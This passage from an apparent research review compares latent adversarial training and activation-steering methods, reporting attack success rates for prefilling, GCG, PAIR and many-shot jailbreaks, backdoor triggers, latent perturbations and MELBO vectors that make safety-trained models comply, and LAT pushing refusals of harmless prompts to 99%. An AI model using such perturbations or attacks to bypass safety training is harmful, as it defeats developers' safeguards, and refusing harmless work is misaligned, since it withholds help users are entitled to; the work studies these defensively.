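Casper and colleagues tested whether this difference matters for training by comparing LAT with random perturbations of the same norm. In image classification, LAT produced the most robust model at every level of ordinary accuracy. In text classification, LAT was better mainly among models that balanced ordinary performance and robustness. Among the other models, random perturbations sometimes did as well or better.

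The results for text generation were less consistent. In some configurations, training with random perturbations entrenched trojans, as LAT sometimes did, so choosing the direction adversarially can't be the only cause. All of these runs also included further training on clean data, which may have contributed.

Random perturbations can still be powerful if they are long enough. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, rescale a random vector so that its components have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as those of the activation. For any vector with D components,

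‖h‖² = D(μ² + σ²)

so the perturbation is exactly as long as the activation itself. This is a relative norm of 1, ten times the limit in the earlier example of a relative budget.

Gu and colleagues collected 4,862 cases in which perturbing an activation made a model give a harmful answer. They then fine-tuned models while perturbing the layers where these attacks tended to succeed. The models became more robust on held-out cases and kept their general abilities. Perturbation training can therefore work without an adversary that searches for a new direction for every example. But training and testing both involved perturbed activations, so it is still unclear whether the models are better protected against harmful prompts, which is the purpose of LAT.

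### Targeted and untargeted adversaries

Two adversaries with the same budget can also teach a model different things if they have different goals. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted LAT, the untargeted version fell far behind on two attacks:

- prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer
- greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to find a string of tokens that makes the model comply

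Both attacks try to get the model to begin a compliant answer. An untargeted adversary can succeed by making the model produce nonsense, so it may often push the model into states that have little to do with compliance. This could explain why training against it prepares the model less well for these attacks.

The targeted version produced more robustness than the untargeted one because of its adversary's goal rather than a larger radius, but it also did more harm to general performance. The untargeted version, in turn, did more harm than ordinary refusal training.

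Researchers can also search for powerful directions without training the model against them. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) describes MELBO, a method that looks for a vector of fixed length R that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. MELBO needs no examples of the behaviour it finds. Some of the vectors made safety-trained chat models comply with harmful requests.

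For very small R, the change at the later layer is about Jv, where J is the Jacobian between the two layers, and the best v points in the direction that J stretches most. This direction stays the same as R grows, until the linear approximation is no longer accurate. MELBO uses larger vectors, to which the model responds nonlinearly. If R is too small, the model's behaviour barely changes, and if R is too large, the text becomes incoherent. A LAT developer could use the same search before training to look for a range of radii between these extremes.

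### Robustness and capability

The table gives Sheshadri and colleagues' main results for Llama-3-8B-instruct, which show how much robustness LAT can add. The last row is for refusal training combined with LAT and attacks on the embeddings. The four columns on the right show how often attacks succeeded. In PAIR, another language model repeatedly rewrites the harmful request. The many-shot attack fills a long prompt with examples of compliance and adds a GCG string.

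| Training | MMLU | Benign requests answered | Prefilling | PAIR | GCG | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 100% | 48.8% | 8.9% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Refusal training | 63.9% | 100% | 13.5% | 14.3% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Refusal training with LAT | 61.3% | 99.8% | 6.8% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone blocked most attacks other than PAIR. The combined method roughly halved the success rate of prefilling and cut that of the other attacks by about three-quarters or more. It also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 percentage points and took nine times as much computation as refusal training. The comparison does not separate the effect of LAT from that of the embedding attacks.

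The success rates also depend heavily on the grader. For the original model, one automatic grader counted 8.9% of PAIR attacks as successful and another counted 54.0%. Sheshadri and colleagues found similar differences between training methods with both graders, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the individual percentages.

LAT made a larger difference to backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues compared preference training, in which a model learns to favour harmless answers over harmful ones, with and without LAT. They rated the answers with a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores. In one backdoored model, answers to prompts with the trigger scored −6.95 before training, −1.27 after preference training alone and 2.78 when LAT was added. Without the trigger, the scores were 4.13 after preference training alone and 3.92 with LAT. The adversary had no access to the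 trigger, so the improvement is good evidence that training against latent attacks can make a model safer on an input its developers have not found.

In the film-review experiments, LAT reduced GCG's success rate from 97–99% to 2% on Llama, 10% on Qwen and 14% on Pythia, and lowered ordinary accuracy by one to five percentage points. It worked far less well on a password-matching task with prompts of 12 to 20 tokens, where GCG still succeeded 88% of the time. The attack adds ten tokens, which is a large change to such a short prompt. Training on adversarial text gave the best protection there, so robustness to latent perturbations does not always transfer to attacks on the input.

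Standard capability tests can miss a large rise in refusals of harmless prompts. When the LPA researchers gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, the original model refused 53% of them. LPA raised this to 66%, and targeted LAT raised it to 99%. The researchers had stopped LAT as soon as the model's scores on standard benchmarks began to fall, so the benchmarks gave little warning.

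This seems to conflict with Sheshadri and colleagues' finding that their model answered 99.8% of benign requests. Those requests resembled harmful ones in style, but the 1,000 prompts in the later test were chosen because widely used models tend to refuse them. The models and the methods of counting refusals also differed. Together, the results suggest that LAT can leave a model helpful on clearly benign requests while making it refuse almost everything that resembles a harmful one.

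*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* compares LAT with a method that steers along selected SAE features. On three of four models, LAT reached a higher maximum safety. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two were about equally safe, but LAT reduced the model's usefulness much more. LAT also had about twice as much training data. A user can adjust a steering coefficient at any time, whereas a developer who wants a different trade-off from LAT has to train another model, for example with a different radius.

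### When a perturbation erases the prompt

A useful budget has an upper limit, because the model can only learn to answer correctly if the perturbed activations still contain enough information about the prompt. Suppose two prompts have different correct answers, y₁ and y₂, and their activations are less than 2ε apart. The adversary can then move both activations to the midpoint between them. If this removes every difference between the prompts, the model must give the same prediction for both. The probabilities of y₁ and y₂ add up to at most 1, so the average loss can't fall below

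ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats

however long training continues. If ε is larger than the whole distance between the activations, the adversary can replace one prompt's activation with the other's, and training then rewards the model for answering a question that its activations no longer contain.

The limit depends on the closest pairs of prompts that need different answers, so the average distance between activations, such as 82 in GPT-2, can be a poor guide. A whitened or output-sensitivity budget has a similar limit, with the distance measured in its own norm.

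In a transformer, the perturbation may not erase all the information in the prompt. If the adversary changes only the prompt tokens at layer 8, later tokens in the answer can still receive information from the original prompt through attention in the earlier layers. The first token of the answer is more exposed, because the model predicts it from the last prompt token, which the adversary has changed. In the film-review experiments, the model can also recover information from tokens before the last 20. These routes raise the largest usable radius and make it depend on which tokens and layers the adversary perturbs.

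The limit disappears if every training prompt has the same correct answer. In refusal training, the model should refuse every perturbed prompt, so it can reach a low loss without using the prompt. The benign prompts that preserve its helpfulness are unperturbed, so the objective doesn't require it to recognise a benign request under attack. A very large radius may therefore teach the model to refuse whenever its activations look unusual or vaguely harmful. This could be one cause of the 99% refusal rate, although nobody has tested how that rate changes with ε.

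LPA has the same property, since the correct answer to every training statement is "I do not agree with this statement". This may help explain why a radius as large as 6 was usable. When the researchers mixed desirable and undesirable statements, so that the model had to read each one to know the answer, the trained models were about as robust but lost more capability. But training only on desirable statements also reduced capability more, even though the correct answer was again always the same, so conflicting answers are not the whole explanation.

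A simple test would be to perturb benign prompts as well and train the model to answer them helpfully. The radius at which the model could no longer both refuse harmful requests and answer benign ones would be an estimate of the upper limit for that model and task.

### Euclidean distance inside the unlearning loss

Some training methods also use Euclidean distance in the loss itself. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) aims to remove hazardous knowledge by changing the activations at one layer. For text that the model should forget, it moves each activation h towards a fixed random vector. For other text, it keeps h close to the original model's activation, h₀. With the adversary's perturbation included, the loss averages these two terms over tokens:

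- text to forget: ‖h + δ − cu‖²
- text to retain: α‖h − h₀‖²

Here u is a random vector of length 1, and Sheshadri and colleagues use c = 6.5 and α = 1200. The adversary chooses δ to make the model better at predicting the text it should forget.

Adding LAT lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from 28.4% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing. The model also relearned less after up to 20 rounds of training on two examples, scoring 43.0% on a similar biology test, compared with 50.3% without LAT. But LAT also lowered its scores on two tests of general ability, by 1.2 percentage points on MMLU and 2.1 on AGIEval.

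Results were best when the adversary perturbed the layer just before the one where RMU compares activations. When Sheshadri and colleagues moved the attack one layer earlier, they had to use a smaller radius, because otherwise the model failed to unlearn. The residual stream carries δ forward, and the extra layer can amplify it before the comparison. The layers after the attack must cancel the perturbation to reach RMU's target activation. This is stricter than requiring the right answer, because RMU penalises any difference from the target, even one that would not affect the output.

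The retain term makes similar assumptions about the activations of other text. Because α is 1200, moving a retained activation by 1 adds as much to the loss as leaving a forgotten one about 35 away from its target. Like any Euclidean measure, this penalty ignores how much activations naturally vary and how the change affects predictions. An experiment that whitened the adversary's budget but kept the RMU loss would therefore still use Euclidean distance in two of the three places where the method measures a change.

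## Side effects of steering at a given budget

A Euclidean budget controls the side effects of steering only if vectors of equal length do roughly equal damage. Several studies from 2026 report steering strength relative to the length of the activations, which makes this easier to check.

### Three ways to report steering strength

- The raw coefficient α is simple to report but hard to compare between vectors or models.
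- A fraction of the layer's mean length divides the length of the added vector by the average activation length at that layer. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses this measure.
- A fraction of each token's own length is the relative norm described earlier. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use this one.

An experiment by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen shows how to convert between a vector's absolute length, its length relative to the layer's mean activation length, and its length relative to each token's own activation. They added three SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B with a coefficient of 10. The sum of the three unit vectors has length 1.79, so the added vector has length 17.9. This is 0.51 of the mean activation length at that layer, which is 35. The same vector is 0.72 of the activation length for a token whose activation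 has length 25, and 0.36 for one whose activation has length 50. Scaling the vector to 0.51 of each token's own activation length would instead give it lengths of 13 and 26 for these two tokens.

### The behaviour-capability frontier

Raj asked how strongly a user can steer a model before it loses too much general ability. The study covers four chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. All the steering vectors come from Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA).

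A capability budget ε of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points limits the loss of accuracy on three protected benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). The procedure has four steps:

1. For each behaviour, find the layer where steering has the largest combined effect in both directions, ignoring capability.
2. At that layer, try coefficients between −2 and 2. For each one, compute a 95% lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy on each benchmark.
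3. Keep the coefficients for which all three bounds are at least −ε, and choose the one with the largest behavioural gain. If no useful coefficient qualifies, leave the model unsteered.
4. Freeze the layer and coefficient, then test them on new questions.

For example, if accuracy fell by 1 point with a lower bound of −2.4, the coefficient would fit the 3-point budget but not the 1-point budget.

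The behavioural gains carried over to new questions almost unchanged. Across 109 different settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.5 percentage points on average on the selection data and 12.4 on the test data. Capability was less predictable. With the 1-point budget, the procedure left the model unsteered in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 settings passed both the behavioural and capability tests. With the 3-point budget, 40 of 55 passed, and with the 5-point budget, 43 of 56.

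Some settings may fail the 1-point limit only because of sampling error. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 6% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. Accuracy stays the same, but the 95% interval for the change in accuracy extends to about 1.2 points below zero, so the setting fails.

The budget also limits losses only on the benchmarks it covers. At the settings chosen for the 3-point budget, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by an average of 10 points. The GSM8K figure is rough because each setting had only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear fall individually. The average fall is still more than three times the loss the budget allowed on the protected benchmarks.

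### How well relative strength predicts capability loss

Raj correlated these two losses with the length of the steering vector as a fraction of the layer's mean. In the table, Pearson correlations measure how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman correlations measure how well the two rankings agree.

| Model | Mathematics, Pearson | Mathematics, Spearman | Perplexity, Pearson | Perplexity, Spearman |
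|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| All four | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

(The perplexity columns use its logarithm, the average prediction loss per token.)

Longer vectors clearly tend to do more damage. For mathematics, the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for (the squared Pearson correlation) ranges from 12% in Qwen2.5 to 67% in Llama 3.1. Noise from the small test probably lowers these figures. For perplexity, the correlation is lower when all four models are pooled than within any one of them. The same relative length therefore seems to damage some models more than others, so dividing by activation length does not make them fully comparable.

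The data are little help in judging the effect of layer choice, because the chosen layers are close together within each model (layers 11 to 13 in Llama 2, for example). The correlations also mix different vectors with different lengths, so they do not show whether two vectors of the same length do the same damage.

### Equal lengths, unequal damage

The most direct evidence comes from Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, who subtracted six sets of three SAE features in Qwen3-1.7B, with 72 completions for each set. One is the philosophy-related set discussed earlier. The other five are control sets that match it in length, and their features are active on ordinary prompts but have no special connection to philosophy. The table gives the share of completions that a simple detector flagged as degenerate, and the variety of the vocabulary relative to unsteered text.

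| Features subtracted | Length | Degenerate | Vocabulary variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy set | 956 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Control set A | 961 | 27.8% | 0.30 |
| Control set B | 948 | 8.3% | 0.77 |
| Control set C | 943 | 15.3% | 0.69 |
| Control set D | 964 | 54.2% | 1.17 |
| Control set E | 948 | 8.3% | 0.39 |

The rate of degenerate text differs by a factor of 13 between perturbations whose lengths differ by about 2%. A relative norm would not have helped, since all six sets act at the same layer on the same six prompts. The perturbations are very large, more than half as long as the average activation, so smaller ones might differ less.

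Raj's study tested a more moderate strength, fixing the push at 0.2 of the layer's mean length. It steered one behaviour at a time and measured the change in each of the other six, giving 1,176 measurements over four models and seven depths. At 42% of the model's depth, steering changed the probability of the other behaviours' answers by an average of 3.6 percentage points. This was two to six times the average at the other six depths, which ranged from 0.6 to 1.6 points, even though the relative length was the same.

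Steering also worked best near that depth in three of the four models, so part of the larger side effect may accompany a larger intended effect. The angle between two steering vectors only weakly predicted the direction of the side effect (a correlation of 0.29) and barely predicted its size (0.04).

### Effects of direction and effects of size

Steering with random vectors of the same length shows how much of an effect comes from the size of the perturbation alone. Comparing steering vectors at equal coefficients can be misleading, because a sum of several feature vectors is longer than a single one.

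In Qwen, adding the three philosophy features with a coefficient of 500 put philosophical vocabulary into 89% of answers to practical requests, such as how to change a tyre. Adding a single feature with the same coefficient had this effect on none of them, but the combined vector is 1.91 times as long. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen doubled the single feature's coefficient to roughly match that length, the rate rose to 56%, so length accounted for more than half of the difference.

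The Llama experiment separates the effects of length and direction more clearly. Subtracting three features with a coefficient of 10 made 21% of answers degenerate, compared with none for one feature at the same coefficient. When one feature was scaled to the same length as the three combined, 12.5% of answers were degenerate, which is statistically indistinguishable from 21% with only 24 answers in each group. Random vectors of that length produced no degenerate text in 120 answers. Length therefore explains most of the difference between one feature and three, and direction explains the difference between features and random vectors.

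Random pushes can disrupt a model more than feature-based pushes of similar length. In Qwen, the same detector flagged 8.5% of completions under random pushes and about 4% under feature-based ones.

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found a more systematic effect of random vectors when steering models between languages. In Qwen 3.5-2B, adding a vector that separates Chinese from English made 99.4% of the output Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. But in some larger Qwen models, random vectors also moved Chinese answers noticeably towards English. A large enough perturbation may make these models fall back on English, even if its direction is random.

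Raj compared CAA vectors with three kinds of control, using 20 control vectors per setting:

- random vectors of the same length
- vectors computed in the usual way from randomly swapped labels
- random vectors adjusted to cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts

On average, none of the three kinds of control produced much of the target behaviour. The CAA vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls in 105 of 109 settings for the first kind, 79 for the second and 92 for the third. The intended effect therefore depends on the vector's direction. Raj did not measure how much the controls reduced accuracy, so it is unclear whether a CAA vector reduces it more than a random vector of the same length does.

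### An audit of normalisation

Differences in vector length can also distort comparisons between models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, towards concepts such as Paris. When they used raw vectors with a fixed coefficient, the vectors ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no clear pattern by model size, so the relative size of the perturbation differed between models. The effect grew steadily with model size, but that alone does not show that larger models are easier to steer.

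Wu and colleagues then set the push to a fraction of the activation's length, chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, and measured the preference for the target over a control concept, such as Paris over Tokyo. With these changes, the trend was no longer statistically significant. The estimated effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73.

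Normalising the length of the push was not enough by itself. With a push exactly as long as the activation, applied two-thirds of the way through every model, 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% of concepts passed all the controls, from the smallest model to the largest. When Wu and colleagues chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, the shares rose to 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%, and the apparent decline with size largely disappeared. The best layer was about 80% of the way through every model, so the fixed layer had been too early for all of them.

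The audit also doesn't show that length caused the original trend. With the better measure of success, even raw vectors at a fixed layer gave no significant trend (0.22 per doubling, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62). That estimate is smaller than the 0.31 found after normalisation, and neither interval rules out a moderate rise. The audit does show that a conclusion about model size can depend on how researchers set the steering strength, and the same would apply to a claim that steering causes more side effects in larger models. Wu and colleagues warn that equal relative length doesn't guarantee an equal effect on the computation.

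### Four directions under one sweep

Xenos and colleagues compared four ways of finding a steering vector. They used the same code to add each vector, at strengths from 0 to 1 times the length of the token's activation vector. Their own method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), uses covariance to choose the vector's direction, to try to remove irrelevant variation such as topic or writing style. In-Distribution Steering instead uses covariance to limit the size of a step.

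CCS starts with the difference between the target concept's average activation and the average over all concepts. For each concept c, let S_c be the matrix that describes how its activations spread around that overall average. CCS computes

A = S_target − r · (average of S_c over the other concepts)

and keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the leading eigenvectors of A. The weight r sets how strongly the method penalises shared variation. Suppose r = 1, the target's spread is 4 along one direction and 9 along another, and the other concepts' spread is 1 and 12. The entries of A are then 3 and −3, so CCS favours the first direction although the target varies more along the second.

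In an experiment with ten concepts, the plain difference of averages had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction for a single topic when about 90% of the examples came from that topic. About 72% of its squared length was therefore irrelevant to the concept, so a user who adds this vector under a length budget uses most of the budget on a side effect. Its score fell by 46%. CCS had a cosine of 0.07 with the topic direction, and its score fell by 12%.

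The next table compares the four directions on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. PCA uses the main directions of variation among the target examples, and RepE uses the direction in which those examples differ most from a reference average. Each figure is the percentage by which steering raised the score for expressing an emotion or personality trait. For each direction, Xenos and colleagues chose the most effective strength at which fluency and relevance to the prompt both stayed above a minimum score out of 100.

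| Direction | Emotions, minimum 50 | Emotions, minimum 85 | Emotions, minimum 90 | Personality, minimum 50 | Personality, minimum 85 | Personality, minimum 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 291% | 236% | 180% | 24% | 18% | 18% |
| RepE | 291% | 229% | 189% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| PCA | 321% | 249% | 201% | 28% | 20% | 14% |
| CCS | 349% | 321% | 276% | 37% | 29% | 17% |

For emotions, CCS had the largest effect at every minimum quality level, and its advantage grew as the minimum rose. For personality, its advantage disappeared at a minimum of 90, but no steering strength met that minimum for one trait under CAA and RepE, so their averages exclude that trait.

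These scores compare each direction at its own best strength rather than at equal lengths. On a separate set of 50 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, the best strength for CCS was at least 0.5 on 44 concepts. The best strength for CAA was 0.1 on 16 concepts, either because longer vectors damaged the text too quickly or because no strength worked. A limit of 0.4 on relative length would have ruled out most of the best settings for CCS, which had the highest average score on these concepts. A single limit for all directions can therefore exclude the best strengths for a good vector while still allowing strengths at which a bad one damages the text.

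### What different measures of damage catch

A small KL divergence can lower benchmark accuracy, while a much larger one can leave it unchanged. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability of 51%. Lowering this to 49% produces a KL divergence of 0.0008 nats and makes the model's answer wrong. Lowering a probability of 99% to 70% produces a KL divergence of 0.31 nats, almost 400 times as much, but the answer is still right. FishBack's lower off-target KL therefore doesn't imply that it preserves accuracy better.

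A benchmark score can also combine several kinds of failure. Srivastav steered Qwen 3.5-2B to reason in Chinese while it answered 200 easy English-language science questions. Moderate steering lowered accuracy from 92% to 80.5%. Only 87% of the responses contained a valid final answer, but 92.5% of those were right, so most of the loss came from formatting. With strong steering, every response was in Chinese and none contained a valid answer.

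Multiple-choice tests miss problems that appear only in longer text. In Raj's free-form tests at settings chosen for the 3-point budget, Llama 3.1 failed to finish 7 of 24 answers when steered away from refusal, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Damage can also build up during a conversation. Xenos and colleagues found that over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, the share of fluent replies under CAA fell from 65% to 13%, while the share that expressed the concept stayed at about half. Under CCS, the share of fluent replies fell from 98% to 83%.

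Automated fluency measures can miss degraded text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's detector checks for very short answers and immediate repetition of words or characters. It flagged nothing in one set of 96 steered answers, yet only 12 of them were free of repeated five-word phrases and had a normally varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. Repetitive text can also score well on perplexity under the original model, because repetition is easy to predict. In the study by Xenos and colleagues, the correlation between human and automated fluency ratings of individual answers was only 0.19, partly because people gave most answers the top score.

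Safety needs separate tests because a model can keep its accuracy and fluency while becoming more willing to answer harmful requests. In Raj's free-form test, steering away from refusal lowered the average refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25 out of 4. Steering towards refusal also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. These averages exclude prompts with unfinished answers.

Perturbations can also harm safety unintentionally. Gu and colleagues' random perturbations, for example, led to harmful answers even though they weren't aimed at refusal. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2025), cited by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, argues that activation steering makes language models less safe. A limit on average KL divergence offers little protection, as the earlier calculation for rare answers implies.

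### How to test the norms against each other

Increasing the strength of a single vector can't show which norm predicts damage best. Doubling the strength α doubles the vector's Euclidean, whitened and output-sensitivity lengths, so all three predict the same ranking. Researchers need to compare many different vectors and use regression to estimate how much each length improves the prediction once the other two are known. Each kind of damage needs its own regression, because a norm that predicts lost accuracy well may predict unsafe answers badly.

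Raj's experiment would be a convenient starting point, since it already includes accuracy and perplexity losses for 56 settings. Adding the other two lengths would require the covariance of the activations at each chosen layer and an estimate of the KL divergence on neutral prompts. Those prompts would have to differ from the ones used to measure damage, or the KL divergence and the damage would partly measure the same thing. The main obstacle is sample size, because a regression with only seven vectors per model could hardly separate the effects of three lengths that tend to rise together.
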